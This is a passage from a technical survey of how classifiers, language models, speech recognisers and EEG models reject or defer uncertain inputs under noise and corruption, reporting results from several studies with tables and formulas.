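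Although the monitor accepted fewer images as severity increased, the error rate on accepted images rose from 1.0% to 6.4%, about sixfold, while the error rate on all images roughly tripled. At every severity, coverage was lower than the committee's overall accuracy, so a perfect rejection rule could have accepted the same number of images without any errors. The selective-classification gap at these operating points therefore also grew from 1.0 to 6.4 points.

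The same threshold also handles unknown classes. It refused 86% of images from CIFAR-100 and 90% of photographs of house numbers, where almost any answer would be wrong. Jung and Lau did not test the softmax score or the logit margin on the same committee, so their experiment does not show whether disagreement among sixteen networks is worth the extra computation.

### Models that may answer "unknown"

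Large vision-language models take an image and a written instruction, so the operator can use a simpler kind of rejection by telling the model that it may decline. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested six such models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT4o-mini, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, and four versions of Qwen 2 and 2.5. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that fit the ten CIFAR-10 categories, damaged them with Gaussian noise, defocus blur, pixelation or superimposed patterns, and asked each model for the category. In a second run, they added a sentence telling the model to return "unknown" if the image was ambiguous.

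Without that sentence, accuracy fell as the noise increased, although some of the larger models refused very noisy images unprompted. With it, the models refused more images as the corruption grew, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher. Wang and Nalisnick present these results as curves, which show refusals and accuracy rising together, as they did for Jung and Lau's committee.

This method has no threshold that the operator can adjust to trade coverage for accuracy. Each wording of the instruction produces one combination of the two. Llama and Qwen 2 were also more sensitive to the wording than the other models.

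Wang and Nalisnick obtained a graded score by asking each model for 20 descriptions of the same image, with some randomness in the output. They turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and calculated one minus the average similarity between the lists. Noisy images produced more varied descriptions than clean ones, as did images that a model had declined compared with those it had answered. Like Monte Carlo dropout, the method measures variation between repeated runs, but it works with models whose internal values are not public. It requires 20 runs per image.

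Both methods failed on photographs of galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick used 5,000 images with records of how much volunteers agreed on the galaxy's shape. As the volunteers disagreed more, the models' accuracy fell sharply, the option to answer "unknown" helped only marginally, and the descriptions became no more varied. The models had probably learned too little about galaxies to detect what was unclear.

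Another test shows the opposite fault, declining valid images. The models had to sort pictures of heart traces into normal and abnormal and decline pictures of random lines. GPT4o-mini declined all 500 pictures of random lines, but these made up only 36% of the images it declined, so it must also have declined almost 890 of the 1,000 genuine traces. The largest Qwen model declined about 760 of them. With everyday photographs, however, the same two models each declined fewer than 50 of 1,800 valid images while catching at least 97% of the photographs outside the ten categories.

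Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may be better at recognising when they cannot make out an image. The results on galaxies and heart traces show that success on noisy photographs of cats and cars is weak evidence of how well any model will handle specialist images.

### Deferring retinal images to a doctor

Screening for eye disease suits rejection because a specialist can examine the cases that the model rejects. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two ways of choosing those cases. One sets a threshold on an uncertainty score. The other, learned deferral, adds a "defer" class and trains the model to predict it when the expected penalty for a mistake exceeds the penalty for asking the specialist.

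Wundram and Baumgartner used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. All seven methods used ResNet-50 networks. Because a model that labelled every eye healthy would be right about 97% of the time, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes. Before any deferral, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.77, and several models detected only about half of the glaucoma cases.

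On uncorrupted images, balanced accuracy rose with the number of deferred cases for three uncertainty methods:

- the plain softmax score;
- SWAG, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's weights from the later steps of training and draws ten versions of the network from it;
- a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for every weight.

By contrast, Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy fell steadily as it deferred more cases, which means it sent the doctor images that the model would have classified correctly.

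The two learned methods improved at first and then deteriorated, one after deferring about 15% of cases and the other after about 40%. The two-stage version, in which a second network uses an ensemble's outputs to decide whether to defer, had learned a shortcut. It mostly deferred images of diseased eyes, whether or not the ensemble would have classified them correctly. The model was therefore not identifying its own errors, although its behaviour might look like caution in a screening programme.

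Wundram and Baumgartner then added Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise to the test images at five levels. Blur had little effect on most methods. Noise did more damage, and at the middle level only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more images. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate. With the one-stage method, lowering the penalty for deferral, which should lead to more deferrals, sometimes led to fewer.

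Thresholds for the uncertainty methods were hard to set because most uncertainty values lay close to zero. A small change in the threshold could switch a system from deferring few images to deferring all of them. The Bayesian network's values were so small that usable thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Wundram and Baumgartner favour SWAG, but the evidence covers one disease, one dataset and two artificial corruptions.

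Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. None of the models classified these images acceptably, so the researchers did not measure deferral on them. When a model gets so few answers right, the remaining options are to reject nearly every image or to improve the model.

### Rejection compared with more robust models

Training a model to cope with damaged images increases the number of correct answers, which rejection cannot do. None of these studies trained a model on common corruptions and compared the result with rejection on the same images. Jung and Lau's experiment comes closest, but its perturbations are adversarial.

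The eight original networks and the full committee of sixteen were tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with weak adversarial changes. Both used the threshold at which the original eight accepted about 90% of clean photographs. The approximate counts below, per 1,000 altered images, are calculated from the reported percentages.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight, no rejection | 659 | 341 | 0 |
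| Original eight, with rejection | 638 | 98 | 264 |
| All sixteen, no rejection | 824 | 176 | 0 |
| All sixteen, with rejection | 627 | 30 | 343 |

Rejection alone prevented 243 errors and withheld only about 20 correct answers. The specialists alone prevented fewer errors, about 165, but replaced them with correct answers. If a person handles every rejected image correctly, rejection alone gives about 902 correct results and the full committee with rejection gives about 970. If rejected images go unanswered, the full committee without rejection gives the most correct answers, 824.

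Under a stronger attack, rejection depended heavily on the model. The original eight networks still accepted 66% of the images and were wrong on 82% of those, because the attack had made them agree on wrong answers. The full committee accepted only 22%, but was still wrong on about half of those.

The comparison favors the specialists because they had trained on the same kind of weak change that the test used. The number of networks also doubles, so the training is not the only difference. A specialist trained on one kind of noise might help much less with fog.

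Results on ordinary corruptions also favor using a better model where one is available. After Cattelan and Silva corrected the scores of their 84 networks, accuracy almost completely determined how well each network performed with rejection on clean photographs. More accurate networks were also better at ranking their own answers, and this relationship held for the six networks they tested on ImageNet-C. Higher accuracy therefore means fewer errors and tends to bring a better ranking for rejecting those that remain. For the ResNet-50 at severity 2, each additional percentage point of accuracy would also add about 1.2 points to the maximum coverage at which it could match its clean accuracy.

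In Heng and Soh's experiments, choosing the stronger classifier also reduced the risk more than any choice of score did for the weaker one. On the combined clean and corrupted photographs, EVA, the stronger classifier, had an average selective risk of 6.4% with the plain softmax score, while CLIP had 11.1% with the best of eleven scores.

Rejected images can also be used to train a more robust model. Jung and Lau collected the images that their committee rejected, trained four more networks on them, and sent later rejections to these networks instead of to a person. On a mixture of clean and adversarially altered photographs, coverage rose from 47% to 76%, and accuracy on accepted images stayed near 95%. They did not test this on CIFAR-10-C, and operators who wanted to try it on fog or blur would first have to label the rejected images.

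## Experiments on corrupted text

One wrong letter can change a language model's input considerably, whereas blur degrades a photograph gradually. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list, and the model looks up a learned set of numbers for each one. Common words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer usually breaks misspelled words into fragments. "Temperature" might be a single token, while "temprature" might become "temp", "r" and "ature". The model must then infer the intended word from the fragments and the surrounding words, which is hardest in a short message.

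*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) gives examples from models that sort requests to a voice assistant. For "open temperature", one model chose the category for weather questions with a probability of 0.9993. For "open temprature", it chose the category for playing music with a probability of only 0.33, which almost any threshold would have rejected. A single typo in a Portuguese question about cat groomers also changed the category, but with a probability of 0.92, which many thresholds would accept.

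Both typos came from a search for the most damaging change, so they are adversarial examples, not common corruptions. One such typo was enough to change 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions. The overturned decisions had a median probability of 0.9999 on the clean text, so a high score there does not mean that an answer would survive a typo, although a runtime monitor scores the text it receives, including any typos.

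Some edits change the right answer as well as the input. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2027) swapped characters in arithmetic word problems, and only 46% of the problems kept all their numbers intact. An edit that turns "15 apples" into "51 apples" makes the original answer incorrect, so it is not a common corruption in the strict sense.

Other edits look harmless but remove something the model relies on. Brom and Weigang trained a model to tell real from fake Portuguese news. Typos lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, but removing the punctuation lowered it by 34.3. Fake articles in the data had more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the model had learned to use them.

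### Rejection on new domains and languages

Much of the research on rejecting text concerns new domains and languages rather than spelling errors. A new domain brings different topics and styles, while a typo damages words the model may know well, so results from one may not apply to the other.

The standard comparison is *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022), which tested rejection on 17 datasets with BERT, a 2018 language model. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting duplicate questions, and answering questions about a passage. The tests used data like the training data, data from other sources, and adversarial examples. One adversarial set includes spelling errors, but the paper averages its results with those of other sets, so the effect of rejection on typos alone is unknown from this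 study.

No method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs lowered the average selective risk for all six training sets on familiar data, for four on data from other sources, and for only one on adversarial data. Its largest gain was on duplicate questions from other sources, where it cut the average risk from 31.7% to 23.6%. Varshney and colleagues write that every alternative did worse than the softmax score on adversarial data. Their tables contain a few exceptions, such as a fall from 32.4% to 31.7% after training with softened labels, but these are too small and scattered to change the conclusion.

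Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, measured how much rejection helps when the model withholds only a few answers. The tests involve new domains and languages and add no typos, although the word "noise" is in the title. They trained a multilingual version of BERT to label sentences in five languages as simple or complex, then tested it on similar sentences and on encyclopedia articles, some in languages absent from the training data.

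The experiments use macro F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. F1 for a class is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the fraction of sentences given that label that belong to the class, and R is the fraction of the class's sentences that the model finds. The table shows the gain in macro F1 on the accepted sentences, in percentage points. The dropout score is the largest class probability after averaging over 20 runs.

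| Test sentences | Score | 1% rejected | 5% rejected | 10% rejected | 15% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, familiar domain | Softmax | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| English, encyclopedias | Softmax | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| English, encyclopedias | Dropout | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Catalan, encyclopedias | Softmax | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Catalan, encyclopedias | Dropout | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

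On English encyclopedias, rejecting by softmax score helped much less than in the familiar domain, while rejecting by dropout score helped about as much. In Catalan, rejecting by softmax score made the results worse. Of the 5% of Catalan sentences it rejected, 32% were wrong, compared with roughly 36% of all Catalan sentences, as inferred from the published recall figures, so random rejection would have done slightly better.

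Even in the familiar domain, most rejected predictions were correct. At 10% rejection in English, 37% of the rejected predictions were wrong, so for every 1,000 sentences, rejecting by softmax score avoided about 37 errors and withheld about 63 correct predictions.

Khallaf and Sharoff also write that rejecting the most uncertain 1% of sentences "captures 58.0% of errors on average", but this figure must be the share of rejected predictions that were wrong. At their average accuracy of 81.8%, the classifier gets 182 of 1,000 sentences wrong, so rejecting ten sentences can catch at most ten of those errors, or 5.5%. Their figure for random rejection supports this reading, because it is close to the classifier's overall error rate, as the share of wrong predictions in a random sample would be. If 58.0% of the rejected predictions were wrong, rejecting ten sentences would catch about six errors,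 or 3.2% of the total.

The corrected figure is still a good result, but it is based on the best scores and very few sentences. Arabic had the highest value, 66.7%, and 1% of each of its five test portions is only about three sentences.

### A promise of 95% accuracy

Wang and colleagues reported no rejection results for their corrupted dialogue system. Brom and Weigang tested whether a threshold chosen on clean text still works when people make typing errors.

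They used two models that receive a message, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. Jev is available only through its maker's online interface, while Laya can be downloaded and trained further. The task was to choose the purpose of a request to a voice assistant from five options. The test had four steps:

1. Draw a calibration sample from 1,000 clean messages.
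2. Choose the lowest threshold at which a cautious estimate of accuracy on the accepted messages is at least 95%.
3. Apply that threshold to 1,000 other messages, either clean or with errors added.
4. Count the promise as broken if accuracy on the accepted messages is below 95%.

Brom and Weigang repeated this with 1,000 calibration samples. For a threshold with n accepted messages, c of them answered correctly, their cautious estimate was the 5th percentile of Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1). A threshold can pass only if it accepts at least 58 calibration messages, and with exactly 58 every answer must be correct.

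The mixed noise in the table puts typos in 10% of words, swaps some neighbouring words, and removes capitals, punctuation and accents. The last two columns show how often the promise failed across the calibration samples.

| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed noise | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, mixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
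| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya, further trained | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, further trained | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Brom and Weigang tolerate failure for up to 5% of the calibration samples. In the twelve conditions with typos or mixed noise, the further-trained Laya exceeded that limit in eleven, with failure rates of 95% to 100%, and Jev in nine, with rates of 13% to 81%. A second rule, which carries a formal guarantee for inputs like the calibration sample, failed just as often. Typos caused most of the degradation. Swapping neighbouring words or removing punctuation had almost no effect on this task.

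With mixed noise, the model's accuracy on all messages was 93.9%, so although the promise failed with nearly every calibration sample, it probably failed by about one percentage point or less. The monitor hardly rejected anything, because the further-trained Laya was already more than 95% accurate on clean messages. In a related test with the same target, the rule let it answer about 999 of every 1,000 messages.

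Whether the promised accuracy holds depends on what Brom and Weigang call slack, the accuracy on accepted messages minus the promised accuracy. When they calibrated Jev in English and applied the threshold to 51 other language versions of the same messages, the slack was 1.2 points. The promise held in all eight versions where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and failed in all 43 where it fell by 1.2 or more. A drop too small to measure reliably can also make the promise fail. On news headlines, typos changed Jev's accuracy by half a point, which is within the margin of error, yet the promise of 95% failed for 20% of the calibration samples.

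The main results show that the monitor did not reject enough of the additional errors when typos appeared, but they do not give coverage on the noisy messages, so it is unclear how many more messages it rejected.

Brom and Weigang recommend calibrating on messages with the same kinds of noise as real traffic. Their results for languages suggest that this can leave most messages unanswered. When they calibrated the released Laya separately in each of 51 languages, the rule with the formal guarantee met it in 35, but the model typically answered only 45 of 1,000 messages. After further training, the typical model answered 752 of 1,000, but the guarantee held in only 20 languages.

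Another remedy is to train the model on noisy text. Adding random errors to half of the training messages raised accuracy on Portuguese text with mixed noise from 93.0% to 94.6%, without a measurable loss on clean text. Accuracy on clean messages was 96.4%, so the training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

### When confidence stops ranking answers

A threshold that is too lenient can be corrected with new calibration data, as long as the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yadav and colleagues measured how well confidence scores maintain this ranking when characters are swapped. They gave four models 400 arithmetic word problems and calculated how often a random right answer received a higher score than a random wrong one. Ranking the answers by chance would give a value of 0.5.

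LLaMA and Qwen write an answer one token at a time, from left to right. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which start with a row of hidden positions and fill them in over several steps, beginning with those they are most confident about. The confidence in an answer with n tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

confidence = (p(1) · p(2) · … · p(n))^(1/n).

| Model | Type | Ranking, clean text | Ranking, swapped characters |
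|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Left to right | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |

LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. At that level of confidence, a threshold of 0.95 would accept almost every error. A higher threshold would reject more errors, but it would not improve the ranking of answers by confidence. Temperature scaling brought LLaDA's confidence much closer to its accuracy but left the ranking score at 0.575.

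The two left-to-right models did better under noise, but four models are too few to establish a general difference between the designs. The difference between LLaMA and LLaDA could also be due to chance.

Swapping characters at random produces errors that people seldom make, so Yadav and colleagues also replaced 15.9% of the words with misspellings from a list compiled by Wikipedia editors. This left every number intact, and LLaDA's ranking fell only to 0.633. However, they report an accuracy of 76.5% with the misspellings and 56.0% on clean text. Misspellings should not make arithmetic easier, so the two runs probably used different settings, and the small fall in ranking may not reflect the effect of the misspellings alone.

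Typos can also raise uncertainty about answers that remain correct. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a system that looks for signs of stress, depression or suicidal thoughts in posts on the website Reddit. For each of K classes, it estimates an amount of evidence e(k), which is zero or more, and its uncertainty is

K / Σ (e(k) + 1), with the sum over all classes k.

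With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives an uncertainty of 0.20, and evidence of 1 and 1 gives 0.50. But strong evidence for both classes, such as 8 and 8, gives only 0.11, because the formula measures lack of evidence, not conflict between the classes.

On clean posts about stress, a random wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a random right one 81% of the time by this measure of uncertainty, compared with 53% for Monte Carlo dropout. Ruan and colleagues then deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped characters, with a probability of up to 0.25 per character in the main test. At 0.25, about three in four five-letter words contain an error. Wrong answers still had higher uncertainty than correct ones, but the uncertainty of correct answers rose too. A fixed threshold would therefore send more correctly classified posts to a person for review as typos increased.

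### What the hidden layers can add

Yadav and colleagues looked for a better score inside LLaDA. They averaged the hidden-layer values over the tokens of an answer to get a list of numbers h, and fitted a simple formula to predict whether the answer was right:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · h + b))).

The weights u and the constant b came from 200 labelled problems with swapped characters. The language model did not change, and the score required no additional answers. On 400 new problems, the score raised the ranking from 0.575 to 0.665. With the human misspellings, it raised the ranking from 0.633 to 0.781.

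The effect on accuracy was smaller. LLaDA got 37.2% of the problems with swapped characters right when it answered all of them. When it rejected half, 42.5% of its remaining answers were right with the original confidence and 50.5% with the new score. Perfect rejection of half the problems would have reached 74.4%.

On the problems whose numbers the noise left intact, a version of the score fitted to both clean and noisy problems improved the ranking from 0.550 to 0.732. This is a larger improvement than on the full set, so damaged numbers do not explain the gain.

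Detecting typos was much easier than detecting wrong answers. Another formula based on the hidden layers distinguished clean from corrupted problems almost perfectly, with a ranking of 0.986, but it reached only 0.548 when used to distinguish right from wrong answers. Adding it to the model's confidence raised the ranking for answer correctness from 0.575 to 0.581. In the speech results, too, a score could identify noisy recordings but not incorrect transcripts.

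A score computed from the question alone can help with rejection, because rejection compares answers to different questions and some questions are harder than others. Yadav and colleagues explain that such a score cannot help to choose between possible answers to the same question. In their data, it still reached 0.647, compared with 0.720 for the matching score computed from the answer. The corruption detector probably failed because typos are a poor indicator of whether a problem has become too hard.

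The hidden-layer score is not reliable enough to use without checking. It improved the ranking on five of eleven tasks and brought no gain on the other six. On one of those six, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, it made the ranking clearly worse. Even on the arithmetic problems, repeating the experiment with different random swaps changed the result by between −0.037 and +0.137. A score fitted on swapped characters also worked on wrong keys and inserted letters, but it did not work on science questions until the researchers refitted it.

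Asking the model again works better when the extra computation is acceptable. When LLaDA solved each problem twice and the score was whether the two answers agreed, the ranking was 0.711. With ten additional answers it was 0.842, at eleven times the computation. Combining the hidden-layer score with one additional answer gave 0.754, but with three or more additional answers, agreement alone was better.

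### Garbled questions and unanswerable ones

A large language model can also abstain by replying that it does not know or by asking what the user meant. Neither Yadav and colleagues nor Brom and Weigang let the models decline, so their results do not show whether a model told that it may decline would do so for the right misspelled questions. The vision-language models that Wang and Nalisnick tested declined more images as noise increased, but this may not carry over to misspelled text, which is encoded differently from an image.

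LLaDA could often partly repair a damaged question. For each wrong answer, Yadav and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the problem without errors and solve the new version. The rewritten problems contained 74% of the original numbers on average. The second answer was correct in 23% of cases and repeated the first mistake in 27%. A system could ask the user to confirm the rewritten question before answering, which might catch some of the misreadings, but the study did not include this step.

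A misspelled question can usually still be answered, but correcting the spelling does not help when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Brom and Weigang tested something close to the second case by asking models to rate the truth of political claims on a six-level scale from the wording alone. Only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident ratings were correct. No threshold could guarantee 90% accuracy, so the monitor rejected everything, which was sensible. However, the claims contained no added typos, so this result does not show that the same monitor would recognise a question garbled beyond repair.

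Brom and Weigang also tested a more extreme case of missing information by removing the user's words and leaving only five similar options. The further-trained versions of Laya still chose the correct option 44% and 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, because they had learned which requests are common. A model that must always choose an option can therefore beat chance without a message to read, and a monitor calibrated on its past accuracy could misclassify these guesses as answers based on the message.

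## Experiments on speech, EEG and robot sensors

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2016, also tested it on speech. They trained a network to turn recorded sentences into phones, the individual sounds of a language, and mixed the test recordings with noise from airports, restaurants, trains and other places. The speakers were still clearly audible, but the network's errors more than doubled. For each of the eight kinds of noise, a random clean recording got a higher score than a random noisy one 98% to 100% of the time.

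Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test whether the score detects bad transcripts, because transcripts can be wrong to different degrees. The result therefore shows only that the score detects noise, not that rejecting inputs would make the accepted transcripts more accurate.

Another of their experiments shows that detecting noise can do little to reduce errors. A more robust network, which labelled short slices of speech, got 29.7% of clean slices and 30.4% of noisy ones wrong. An added module, trained on speech with artificial hiss and rumble, ranked noisy speech as more unusual than clean speech 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 68% to 94% for the softmax score. If half of the slices were noisy, rejecting all the noisy ones would lower the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points and leave half of the speech without labels.

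### What Whisper discards

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has a built-in form of rejection. It works through a recording in 30-second windows and writes the text one token at a time. The paper that introduced it, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), describes checks on three scores:

- The average log-probability is the mean of ln p(i) over the tokens, where p(i) is the probability of token i. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37.
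- The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression. It is high for repetitive text, such as a phrase that the decoder keeps producing in a loop.
- The no-speech probability is the share that the decoder gives to a special token for audio without speech.

Whisper transcribes a window again with more randomness, up to five times, if the average log-probability is below −1 (doubtful text) or the compression ratio is above 2.4 (repetitive text). It can still output the result, because it discards a segment only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.

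These checks had a small effect on ordinary long recordings, such as talks and company earnings calls. Across seven test sets, the average word error rate was 10.6% with or without the repeated attempts. Adding the rule for discarding segments lowered it to 10.2%.

### Invented text in silence and noise

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) therefore measures how often a recogniser outputs any text for such clips. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, and it output text for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). About 35% of these outputs were "Thank you" or "thanks for watching", and they consider Whisper's training on video transcripts a strong factor.

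Two studies ran Whisper on the same collection of city sounds, such as jackhammers and idling engines, and got different results. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), large-v3 produced text for 76% of the clips and the small version for 12%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports 96% and 67%.

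The rejection rules probably explain much of the difference. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe a rule that discards a clip whenever its no-speech probability is high. Aparin and colleagues discard a clip only if its average log-probability is also low, as in Whisper's own rule, and they count every clip that passes. This second condition keeps real speech that was mistakenly given a high no-speech probability, but it also lets through invented text, which they note often has a high log-probability.

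Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also varied the no-speech threshold for the medium version of Whisper. The table gives averages over three collections of non-speech sounds and two sets of English audiobook recordings.

| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips with invented text | Speech clips wrongly rejected | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% | 5.46% |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% | 5.48% |
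| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% | 5.54% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% | 5.77% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 prevents more than half of the cases of invented text and rejects fewer than seven more speech clips per 1,000. Lowering it does little for large-v3, because the score is low for most of the clips that should be rejected. At a threshold of 0.5, that version still invented text for 46% of non-speech clips, compared with about 47% at the default.

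Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala therefore changed the score. They compared the decoder's hidden-layer values between non-speech clips that produced text and non-speech clips that did not, and found a few directions in which the two groups differed most. During transcription, their method removes the hidden values' components in those directions, which raises the no-speech probability. To avoid disturbing clear speech, it does this only when the initial no-speech probability is at least 0.05. For large-v3, the average rate of invented text fell to 4.1%, but the method rejected 2.9% of the clips in the easier audiobook set and 1.4% in the harder one.

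A separate voice detector, which removes audio without speech before Whisper receives it, looks like the better choice. In the same comparison, it left invented text in 5.2% of non-speech clips and rejected none of the audiobook clips. Word error rates on the two audiobook sets were 2.7% and 4.7% with the detector, lower than the 6.2% and 6.6% with the changed score. However, operators must run a second model.

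Barański and colleagues tested such detectors on recordings that contain both speech and other sounds. They took short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds before or after the speech, sometimes also overlapping it. The added sounds therefore caused the errors in the table.

| Treatment | Word error rate, sounds beside speech | Word error rate, sounds also overlapping speech |
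|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping silences over 20 seconds | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero voice detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Removing repetitions and known invented phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero detector plus removal | 6.5% | 9.4% |

This gain is much larger than the one from rejection in the SpeechBrain systems, where the monitor had to accept or refuse whole recordings. A voice detector rejects only the parts without speech, which have no correct words to lose. The two detectors differ greatly, so the choice of detector matters as much as the decision to use one. The list of known phrases to remove omits "Thank you" because people also say it, although it accounted for a quarter of all inventions.

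A detector can also reject real speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared nine set-ups for dictation, including OpenAI's Whisper-1 service. Whisper-1 had the lowest word error rates on quiet English (5.5%) and whispered English (7.7%), but it produced text for every clip without speech. Another set-up, which filters its input, had a word error rate of 61.1% on whispered speech even with its voice detector switched off, and almost all of the errors were missing words. A third, which cuts the audio at the speaker's pauses, missed 1.8% of whispered words in the main test and 10.4% in another. The paper recommends testing the whole application on both whispers and silence, since testing on only one would favour a system that transcribes everything or one that rejects too much.

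### Confidence in the words

Real speech in heavy noise is a harder problem, because the recogniser should output some text and the difficulty is knowing which words to trust. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) counts a token from Whisper as overconfident if it is wrong and its probability is at least 0.7. A segment made up entirely of such tokens would have an average log-probability of at least −0.36, so it would never fall below Whisper's threshold of −1.

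Developers can set stricter thresholds if the recogniser supplies the scores. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for its transcription service, shows all three segment scores in a response from Whisper-1. For the newer gpt-4o-transcribe and its smaller version, developers can request the log-probability of each token. In the page's example, "knee" has a probability above 0.9999 and the opening "Hey" about 0.35. The version that labels speakers does not offer these scores, so a monitor for it would need other information.

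Token scores allow a system to withhold a few words and keep the rest of the sentence. *RAS* (2026) argues for this approach because discarding a whole sentence also discards the words the recogniser got right. It also points out that word error rate is based on the assumption that the recogniser must transcribe everything. If a system leaves a gap where it could not make out a name, the gap counts as a missing word and receives the same penalty as a wrong name. However, a reader can see the gap and check the recording, but may not notice a wrong name.

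Another model can also handle the doubtful words. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) used a large language model to correct transcripts of people with speech disorders, produced by Parakeet, a newer recogniser. On one set of recordings that was new to the system, the word error rate was 20.0% when the language model made corrections without confidence scores, 10.7% when a confidence threshold limited the corrections, and 10.6% when the language model received the scores along with the words. On another set, the rate was 4.55% with the threshold and 4.69% with unrestricted correction. The threshold results are for the best of several thresholds, so one chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

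Other researchers directly predict how accurately each utterance will be transcribed. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) trains a group of classifiers to estimate each utterance's word error rate. Their inputs include Whisper's word probabilities and the transcripts from a small and a large Whisper model. The system keeps only the utterances with a low predicted error rate. This suits a runtime monitor better than a noise detector does, but the classifiers must be trained on utterances with correct transcripts.

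The evidence is more limited for audio than for images. None of these speech studies reports how a current recogniser's word error rate on accepted speech and the share of speech it rejects change as noise increases, as the level-by-level results for photographs do for images. The invented-text studies measure wrongly rejected speech mainly on audiobooks, which are far cleaner than recordings made in a street or a factory. A threshold that rejects 0.8% of audiobook clips could reject a much larger share of noisy ones. The SpeechBrain results include noisy speech, but only at 99% coverage and with older models.

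### Two scores on brain recordings

The most direct recent test of combined scores uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Philipp Bomatter and Henry Gouk trained a network to label two-second pieces of EEG as normal or abnormal. The data came from more than 2,300 hospital patients, and neurologists had supplied the labels. Bomatter and Gouk then altered the test recordings in five ways that imitate mistakes with equipment or software, each at three settings:

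- They raised the sampling rate from 100 measurements per second to 125, 150 or 200 without telling the network, so the signal looked stretched and smooth.
- They shuffled 10%, 50% or 100% of the channels, as if someone had plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets.
- They changed the reference, the electrode or average against which the equipment measures each voltage.
- They filtered out slow waves, with a cutoff of 2, 4 or 8 hertz.
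- They filtered out fast waves, with a cutoff of 45, 30 or 15 hertz.

None of these changes alters the patient's condition, so the correct label stays the same. Bomatter and Gouk compared two kinds of detectors. Discriminative detectors, such as maximum softmax probability and energy, use the network that labels the EEG. Generative detectors use a second network that learns, without labels, what ordinary EEG looks like. The best generative detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a network that can turn random noise into realistic EEG. SITN runs this process backwards on a recording and checks whether the result resembles the kind of noise the network started from in training. If it does not, the recording is probably unfamiliar.

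The table shows how often each score ranked an altered piece as more unusual than an unaltered one (0.5 is chance). Each row gives results for the strongest setting, except the reference row, because its settings have no clear order.

| Change | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate of 200 | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.942 |
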